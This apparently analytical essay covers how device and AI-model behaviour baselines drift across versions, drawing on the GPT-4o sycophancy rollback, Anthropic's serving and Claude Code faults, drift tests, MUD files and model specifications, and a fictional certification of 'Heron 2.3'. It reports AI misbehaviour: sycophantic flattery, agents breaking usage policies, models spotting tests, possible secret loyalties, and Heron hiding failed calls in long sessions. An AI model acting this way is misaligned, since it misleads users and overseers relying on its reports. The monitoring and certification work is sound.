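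The score for a Dropcam home security camera stayed high through November 2016. The camera went offline on 5 December and came back on 25 December. Its score then fell to 0.01 and stayed near that level throughout January. The team inspected the traffic and confirmed a firmware upgrade, which this camera installs automatically when it restarts. The camera still exchanged packets of the same size with its maker's server, but less often. Its upload rate had fallen from 1,896 to 1,120 bits per second, and its download rate from 584 to 424.

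*SERENIoT* would probably have missed this change, because it records only the protocol, server and port. A coarse baseline stays valid through more updates than a fine one, but it misses attacks that change only the timing or amount of traffic.

Retraining the profile with two more weeks of data restored the score. The researchers added the new data to the old, so the new profile presumably accepts both versions' behaviour. They knew that an upgrade had happened, but the system also detects attacks by the same kind of drop in the score. Anyone who retrains automatically after every drop therefore risks training the profile to accept an attack as normal.

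Some drops in a device's score have other causes. A Triby speaker's score fell for short periods because one of its maker's servers was down. In the study by Hu and colleagues, 40 people used a laboratory furnished like a studio apartment for 87 days, and the changes in device behaviour included a relocated camera, network outages and malfunctions. None of these calls for a new baseline for the whole software version.

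There is little evidence on firmware upgrades. Sivanathan (2019), in *IoT Behavioral Monitoring via Network Traffic Analysis*, summarises the work as detecting attacks and firmware changes in ten devices with over 94% accuracy. But according to the later paper, the tests on those ten devices used staged attacks, and the only firmware upgrade it examines is the Dropcam's. That case shows that an upgrade can permanently invalidate a profile, but not how often this happens.

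### GPT-4o in April 2025

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change the model without its customers installing anything. It may keep the model's name, and it may release the change in stages, so that two customers use different versions on the same day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year. It did not proactively announce this one because it expected the change to be subtle. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, trying to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring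 the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A pool that averaged that week's reports under the name "GPT-4o" would have combined the old version, the new one, and the new one with a different prompt.

Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and their ratings and usage suggested they liked it. Its automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the company's release tests measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

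The users and the experts were answering different questions, since a thumbs-up shows only that a user liked an answer. OpenAI's written specification for its models discourages sycophancy, so the experts' doubts were more relevant to the claim about intended behaviour.

The ratings and the fault also had a common cause in users' preferences. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses to the reward signals used in training, and believes that this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings are a poor check on a model trained on what users like.

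### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Customers can also get different behaviour from identical weights. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the company runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own software, so a fault can affect only one group of machines.

In August and early September 2025, three faults overlapped. The first sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August. On 29 August, a change in how the company distributed its traffic raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second fault made some models insert stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese ones in an English answer. The third came from an error in the software that translates programs for Google's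 chips, and interfered with how the model selected its next word.

About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were much less affected. On Amazon's service, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Users' reports conflicted because the faults produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a user's request reached a wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 16% of requests go wrong and each user makes 50. If the errors are scattered at random, nearly everyone gets about eight bad answers. If routing is perfectly sticky, 16% of users get only bad answers and the other 84% notice no problem. The pool's error rate is the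 same in both cases, but in the second, users' reports can contradict each other and still all be accurate.

Most users would probably have voted that Sonnet 4 had not become worse. That may have been correct for the typical user, but a large minority had a real problem. In its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults. Its own evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

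InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that commentators pointed to the difficulty of serving models on three hardware platforms. "Claude Sonnet 4" is therefore too broad a label for a pool of user reports. Each report should at least name the service through which the user reached the model.

### Three product changes in 2026

A similar case followed in spring 2026, but the cause lay in the product built around the model, not in the model or the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. On 26 March it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The program cleared the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn instead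 of just once, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April the company added an instruction limiting the length of answers.

The dates show how many different products a pool would have combined:

| Period in 2026 | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March–7 April | Lower default effort, and lost reasoning in resumed sessions |
| 7–10 April | Lost reasoning in resumed sessions |
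| 10–16 April | None of the three |
| 16–20 April | Limit on the length of answers |

Users had different experiences even within one period. The first change affected only users who kept the default effort setting, as most did, and the second affected only those who returned to an idle session. Customers who called the model directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected throughout.

The company's staff had trouble reproducing the problems. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, hid the idle-session bug, so the staff were in effect observing a different deployment from the public one. The length limit had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version and to release risky changes gradually. Gradual release limits the harm from a bad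 change, but it also means that a pool contains two versions for longer.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) mentions a user who audited 6,852 session files and another complaint about unannounced changes to the system prompt. Dated records like these are more useful than a survey taken in late April, because an analyst can sort them by period afterwards.

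### Detecting a change that nobody announced

The obvious method is to ask the same questions on different dates, as LiveNerf does. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) is a well-known early example, though the models it tested are now obsolete. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "not prime", so the paper had presented a change in the model's default answer as a collapse in ability.

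Critics made a similar objection to the coding test, in which the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The newer model had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, and the test counted those answers as failures. Chen and colleagues later added non-primes to the prime-number test, and on this revised version accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between the older and newer models. The study showed that a model could change substantially within three months under the same name. The problems with its tests are a reason to find out what changed before calling a model better or worse.

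Suppose the tester is tracking a single rate, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 20% then takes about 46 failed calls before the suspected change and 46 after it. Distinguishing 2% from 4% takes about 1,140 on each side.

A two-sample test can compare whole answers, without the tester having to decide in advance what might change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one in *Model Equality Testing*. It works roughly as follows:

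1. Collect several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts from a trusted copy of the model, and the same from the service under test.
2. Measure how similar the answers are within each collection and between the two. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity within the first collection, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them.
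3. Shuffle the answers to each prompt between the collections many times and recalculate the statistic. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a difference.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median detection rate (power) of 77.4% across various alterations, such as compressing the weights to save computing costs. They also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's openly available Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's original weights. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, but they can compare its current answers with answers saved from an earlier date.

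Repeating a test raises the number of false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 30 independent daily tests of an unchanged model have a 79% chance of producing at least one. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces that chance to 3%, but the tests then miss more real changes. A tester can also collect a new sample after an alarm, and conclude that the model has changed only if that sample confirms it.

Change-point methods examine the results as a continuous series. In one of them, CUSUM, the tester keeps a running score. For a suspected rise from 2% to 20%, each hidden failure adds ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30 to the score, and each failure that the model mentions subtracts 0.20. The score never goes below zero, and the tester raises an alarm when it reaches a limit h. The average wait for a false alarm is at least e^h failed calls, so h = 9.2 gives at least 10,000. After a real change, the score rises by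 about 0.3 per failed call on average, so the alarm comes after roughly 30 of them.

This works best for one deployment at a time. If only 30% of organisations have updated, the combined rate is 7.4%, and at that rate a score for the whole pool tends to drift slightly downward. The score would still reach the limit by chance, but only after several hundred calls.

A pool's main advantage is coverage. If each user is always routed to the same server and 16% of users reach a faulty one, a single tester has an 84% chance of missing the fault, however many questions it asks. With 25 testers assigned to servers independently, the chance that at least one reaches a faulty server is almost 99%. If only 0.8% of users reach a faulty server, that chance falls to 18%.

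Even a large pool of testers will miss a change that their prompts don't trigger. A set of single questions would never have revealed the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour's pause. The fixed set of prompts should include long sessions, interrupted sessions and calls to other programs, and the pool should keep collecting reports from ordinary use.

### Rules for expiring a baseline

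Pool operators need to decide in advance when a baseline stops applying, or they will be tempted to explain away each surprise. These rules follow from the cases above:

1. **Label every report.** For a device, record the model, firmware version and date. For an AI model, also record the service, the application's version, the settings and any known system prompt. Leave reports without a version out of version baselines.
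2. **Open a new baseline for a new version.** Do this when the maker announces one, or when a strict test finds a change and a second sample confirms it. If only one deployment has changed, investigate that deployment first.
3. **Start empty.** Old reports can suggest what to check, but they shouldn't count as votes about the new version.
4. **Keep the new baseline provisional until it has enough reports.** With 100 failed calls, a rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Until then, flag unfamiliar connections instead of blocking them. This gives early adopters working devices but weaker protection.
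5. **List the differences from the old version.** Someone then has to judge whether each one is an improvement.
6. **Keep the old baseline while anyone still uses that version.** Stop updating it when too few deployments report, and mark its date. After a rollback like that of GPT-4o, reopen it once fresh reports confirm that the old behaviour has returned.
7. **Recheck even when the version number stays the same.** Servers, default settings and hidden instructions can all change without a new number.

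Single entries within a baseline also need an expiry time, and it should depend on the size of the pool. Suppose each of n devices shows a behaviour λ times a year on average, at random and independently. To keep the chance of wrongly deleting the entry below 1%, the operator must wait

T = ln(100) / (nλ) years

without a sighting. If a smoke detector senses smoke once in five years on average, λ is 0.2. A pool of 1,000 detectors needs to wait only about eight days, while a pool of ten needs 2.3 years. The formula fails for behaviour that follows the calendar. If cameras contact a certain server only when the clocks go forward, all of them do so on the same day, and any expiry time under a year would delete the entry before they need it again.

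## Adding outside checks and wording the certificate

Even a carefully dated baseline records only what the deployments do, so evidence about what the maker intended has to come from outside the pool. Four kinds of check can supply it, but each misses something different.

| Check | Shared fault it could reveal | Shared fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Behaviour that the specification omits or forbids, such as a contact left over from testing | A quirk that the maker copied into the specification |
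| Tests under changed conditions | Behaviour that depends on the setting, such as software that recognises a test | A quirk that appears in every setting, or only in one that nobody tried |
| Comparison with a separately developed system | A quirk from one developer's code or training | A mistake that both developers made, or a component that both bought |
| Inspection of code or model internals | Rare or dormant behaviour that no observer has seen | Behaviour controlled from the maker's servers, or an accident that looks deliberate in the code |

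### What a manufacturer can declare about a device

The main standard for describing a home device's network behaviour is the Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), also known as RFC 8520, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, reason that a device with a single purpose needs only a few kinds of connection, so its manufacturer can list them. A light bulb may need only the service that lets its owner control it by phone. The standard works as follows:

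1. When the device joins a network, it sends the web address of its MUD file.
2. A program called the MUD manager, which can run on the router, downloads the file and checks its digital signature.
3. The manager may ask the network's administrator for approval.
4. The manager turns the file into filter rules, which the router or switch enforces.

The file has separate lists for traffic from the device and traffic to it. An entry gives the protocol, the port and the other party, which can be a domain name or a class such as "devices from the same manufacturer". It can also require the device to start the connection. The filter blocks all other traffic, except that by default a device may use the local network's name and time services. The file also includes its date and whether the manufacturer still supports the device.

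The file might not name a firmware version. The manufacturer must leave the version out if the firmware can change but the file's web address can't. A pool that sorts its reports by version would then need to find out which versions the file covers.

### Comparing traffic with the file

NIST (2021) demonstrated that MUD can automatically limit a device on a home or small-business network to the traffic it needs. Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues, in *Verifying and Monitoring IoTs Network Behavior using MUD Profiles*, developed a way to measure how closely a device follows its file. Let R be the set of connection types that the device has made, and M the set that the file permits. The two scores are

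dynamic similarity = |R ∩ M| / |R| and static similarity = |R ∩ M| / |M|.

Suppose a camera has made ten kinds of connection, and six of them are among the eight its file permits. Its dynamic similarity is 6/10, or 60%, and its static similarity is 6/8, or 75%. A low dynamic score means that the device is making connections outside its file, but a low static score may only mean that nobody has used all the device's functions yet. An Amazon Echo speaker took about 12 days to reach the full static score, while a light bulb took less than a day.

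When the team infected a test device with the scanning part of the Mirai malware, the device tried 30 new addresses a second and its dynamic score fell towards zero. Some other attacks, including one that floods a device with connection requests, added no new kind of connection and left the score unchanged. Of the 28 products the team studied, 22 had connections regular enough for a tight list. Smart speakers were among the exceptions, because they contact whatever services their owners choose.

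Hamza and colleagues wrote the MUD files from months of recorded traffic because manufacturers had not provided any. Their experiments show that the comparison can detect some attacks, but they don't test whether manufacturers' own files would be accurate. The team also compared its 2018 files with traffic recorded from October 2016. It found that 16 of 24 devices had changed their connections, so an outdated file would raise false alarms about many of them.

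Manufacturers have been slow to adopt the standard. According to He and colleagues, most had not created files, and Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues (2026) still describe adoption as limited in *From Source Code to Network Profile*. One reason they give is that knowledge of a device's connections can be spread over several teams in a large company.

A genuine file can also be applied to the wrong device. Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2026), in *FIDEM*, explain that a hacked device can send the address of another product's file with broader permissions. The signature check succeeds because the file is authentic. The standard includes a more secure method based on device certificates, but the team knows of no available implementation that supports it.

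### When the manufacturer writes its own standard

One objection to MUD is that the manufacturer decides what counts as compliance. If it wants server X to collect customer data, it can list server X in the file, and every camera will comply. The file is then good evidence for the intended-behaviour claim, but it doesn't show that the camera needs to contact the server or that owners want it to. Lear and colleagues don't claim that it does. They write that MUD mainly addresses threats to the device, and they call the file's contents "suggestions" that a network administrator may ignore.

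How well a file shows what the manufacturer intended also depends on how the file was produced. In the earlier calculation, finding server X in a design document lowered the chance of a quirk from 10% to 0.7%, because designers would rarely list a contact they didn't know about. But a manufacturer that generates its file from recorded traffic will list server X whether the contact is deliberate or left over from testing. The chance of a quirk then stays at 10%, because the file only records what the same firmware does.

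Generating the file from source code can repeat the same mistake, but it makes the mistake easier to trace. AutoMUD, a tool that Lotto and colleagues built for this, links each rule to the code behind it and, where it can, marks whether that code is for testing or for the finished product. A reviewer could then see that server X comes from a forgotten test setting. The tool can also find connections that a device makes only after a rare failure, which months of recording might miss. So far the evidence comes from ordinary Linux programs such as curl and OpenSSH, not from a home device's complete firmware.

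Despite the objection, a signed file has some value because it makes an identifiable organisation accountable, and a regulator can ask that organisation about server X. The file could also expose a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with a product before it reaches customers. He and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis of crowd-sourced lists because one such attack could change many devices at once. The altered behaviour would then look normal in a pool, but a file from before the attack would not permit it, unless the attacker could replace the file too.

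Owners can also apply standards that the manufacturer didn't write. Hamza and colleagues checked their 28 files against a policy based on recommended practice for industrial and office networks. Only nine products met all the rules for the office part of the network, and none met those for the industrial control part.

### Published specifications for AI models

The counterpart for AI models is a model specification, a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. According to Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published one, apart from an older set of Google DeepMind rules that may no longer apply.

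OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a mixture of background values and explicit rules. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 405 rules from it, at five levels of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones when rules conflict. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) objected that Anthropic's approach leaves the model to balance competing principles, so the intended behaviour is unclear when values conflict. Anthropic has since published a new constitution.

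For a certificate, the important difference between statements is how much interpretation they need. Chan cites the constitution's instruction to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. Whether an action was drastic is often a matter of opinion, while whether a system followed the instruction "Tell the user when a call fails" is much closer to the yes-or-no question that a jury theorem requires.

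Several studies have tested models against such documents. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models. When each developer's own model judged the answers, Anthropic's model followed Anthropic's principles 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's followed its specification 75.9% of the time, and Google's followed the older DeepMind rules 64% of the time. The team chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so these figures don't show how often the models comply in ordinary use. With only 20 prompts per rule, a score of 80% on one rule has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

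Using a model to judge its own answers creates a common cause of error. Scores averaged over judges from three companies were similar, which is somewhat reassuring. But all the judges made the same mistake when a rule was badly worded. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm called for disclaimers and generic advice, so they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a newer test, run by OpenAI itself. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer, using a short rubric that people had checked. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't reflect how important a clause is or how often it matters in practice. The test also leaves out agents, so it offers little evidence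 about failed calls.

Results for agents can be much worse. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) tested 16 models against their providers' usage policies, which state what customers may use a model for. The models did something their own provider forbids in between 2% of runs (Opus 4.8) and 79% (Grok 4.3). Every scenario involved something the policies prohibit, so these rates don't describe everyday work either.

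The specification can be faulty. Xie and colleagues used an AI model to search OpenAI's specification for contradictions, checked its 13 candidates by hand and confirmed five. For example, one rule requires the model to leave unchanged whatever the user didn't ask it to change, and another requires code to run. If a user asks only for comments on code with a syntax error, the model can't follow both. Xie and colleagues point out that if all models resolve such a conflict in the same way, comparing their behaviour will not reveal it.

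Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did compare behaviour, using over 300,000 queries that force a choice between principles. They report thousands of cases of contradiction or ambiguity. This is far more than the five reported by Xie and colleagues, who counted conflicts between particular rules rather than cases in which a problem arose.

Chan raises the AI version of the objection to MUD. A developer that gave its model a secret loyalty would be unlikely to mention it in a public document, so a model could follow every published rule and still be secretly loyal. Developers under pressure to report good scores could also write vaguer rules.

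### Evidence that doesn't rely on the maker's word

Changing the test conditions is the best way to find behaviour that depends on the setting, as road measurements of Volkswagen's cars showed. For an AI model, a tester can vary the session length, the language, the instructions and the way a call fails. The model may still recognise the new cases as tests, and Anthropic raises this problem about its own audits. The company adds that it deliberately searched for failures, so the rates it found should be read with caution.

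When no specification exists, a separately developed system provides a comparison. If cameras from five unrelated makers stream video without any analytics server, the contact with server X needs an explanation. But a difference alone doesn't show which system is at fault. Zhang and colleagues found that models from four developers rank values differently, and some of those differences may be deliberate. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people working separately can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

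Inspection can find behaviour that has never occurred in use. With a device, a reviewer can search the firmware for server names and for conditions that trigger a connection. Nobody can read a model's weights in this way. Researchers can look for internal patterns that accompany a particular behaviour, but finding none is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. Training records can be more useful for establishing intention. OpenAI, for example, found the cause of the goblin metaphors in the model's training. But outsiders rarely have access to training records.

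### The bound when nobody has seen a deviation

Even if outside evidence settles what the maker intended, a certificate should state how often the system could depart from it unnoticed. If each deployment deviates with probability p, the chance that n independent deployments show no deviation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

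With no deviations in 1,000 independent deployments, the bound is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a pool of this size would contain at least one deviation more than 95% of the time. If the 1,000 deployments have an effective number of 10, putting 10 in the formula gives a bound of about 26%.

The effective number gives only an approximate bound, because it describes the variance of an average and not the chance of seeing no deviations. The bound is exact if the pool consists of ten independent groups of 100 deployments that always behave alike. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a single factor determines the behaviour of all 1,000 deployments, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation is again 0.1, but the chance of seeing no deviations is 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% only when p reaches 50%. Other patterns give bounds below 26%. The operator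 can't tell from a pool without deviations how deviations would cluster, and so has to estimate the correlation from some other behaviour.

Observers can miss deviations too. If they detect only 80%, the operator must divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.3% to about 0.37%.

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the sample. Suppose 2% of real use consists of very long sessions, which the pool never recorded. If the model deviated in all of them, the overall rate could be 0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 2.3%, without contradicting the data. Collecting more short sessions would not reduce the second term.

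### A worked case

Heron 2.3 is a fictional AI model that organisations use for office work and customer service. An operator wants to certify the typical-behaviour claim that Heron tells the user when a call to another program fails. An answer deviates if it omits the failure or presents the call as successful.

Six hundred organisations allow a program to record their failed calls from 1 to 25 September. They all use Heron in English through the developer's own service, in sessions of fewer than 50 exchanges. The operator picks one failed call at random from each organisation, so that large organisations don't outweigh small ones.

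The observer is an AI judge from another company. To test its competence, the operator gives it 200 planted records in which the answer hides a failure and 200 in which the answer mentions it. The judge catches 99 of the 100 answers that falsely report success, but only 85 of the 100 that just omit the failure. It wrongly flags four of the 200 answers that mention the failure. The operator uses a detection rate of 80% for the bound, below the weaker result of 85%, because 100 cases leave some uncertainty.

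In the real records, the judge flags 11 of the 600 answers. People read all 11 and find that each does mention the failure, so the pool contains no confirmed deviations. A false-alarm rate of 2% would produce about 12 such flags.

Next, the operator looks for shared layers. The weights are part of the claim, so sharing them is harmless. The developer's service goes into the certificate as a condition. The system prompts are a bigger problem, because the organisations copied them from only 20 templates, with 30 organisations using each. To estimate the effect, the operator examines a behaviour that does vary, whether Heron retries a failed call. Its correlation is 0.5 between organisations with the same template, and close to zero between those with different ones. If hidden failures cluster in the same way, the effective number is

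600 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) = 39.

With no deviations, the bound for 39 independent deployments is 7.4%. Dividing by the detection rate of 0.8 gives 9.2%. If the second correlation were 0.02 instead of zero, the effective number of deployments would fall to 22 and the bound would rise from 9.2% to about 16%.

Every record lists the version as Heron 2.3, and a fixed set of prompts run daily shows no change. The developer changed a default setting on 26 September, so the operator ends the period on 25 September.

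For the outside check, the operator finds that the developer's published specification requires the model to tell users about failed actions. This supports the claim that the behaviour is intended. The operator then plants failures in realistic work under changed conditions. Heron mentions all 200 failures in short sessions, but omits 17 of 100 in sessions of more than 100 exchanges. A separately developed model omits one of 100 in the same long sessions, so the test set-up probably did not cause Heron's omissions. By the developer's rule, Heron has a fault that the pool could not have revealed. The developer would have to inspect the model and its training to find the cause.

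### The certificate Heron earns and one it doesn't

The operator can issue this certificate:

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Behaviour covered | After a failed call to another program, the answer tells the user about the failure |
| Version | Heron 2.3, with the default settings, through the developer's own service |
| Period | 1–25 September 2026 |
| Conditions | Office work and customer service in English, in sessions of fewer than 50 exchanges, with system prompts from 20 known templates |
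| Result | No confirmed deviations in 600 failed calls, one from each of 600 organisations |
| Error bound | Heron hides fewer than 10% of failures (approximate 95% bound), assuming that organisations with different templates behave independently |
| Shared components | Weights, the developer's service, prompt templates and one AI judge |
| Outside evidence | The developer's specification requires this behaviour |
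| Known exception | Heron hid 17 of 100 planted failures in sessions of more than 100 exchanges |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, default settings or service, if the daily test confirms a change, or if anyone confirms a deviation under these conditions |

A buyer can use a bound of 10% to judge how much the evidence can support, even if the figure seems disappointing for 600 organisations. A hospital might want a much lower bound before relying on Heron to report that a prescription did not go through.

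Heron does not qualify for a certificate that reads "Six hundred organisations found no hidden failures, so Heron is honest about its errors and works as intended more than 99.5% of the time," although every organisation in the pool could truthfully sign the first half.

"Honest about its errors" would include honesty about wrong facts and faulty calculations, which nobody tested. The 99.5% figure was calculated as if the 600 organisations were independent and the judge were perfect. Without a version, period or conditions, the sentence would also seem to cover next year's model and the long sessions in which Heron is known to fail. The developer's specification supports "as intended", and that support would be the same if only six organisations had reported.
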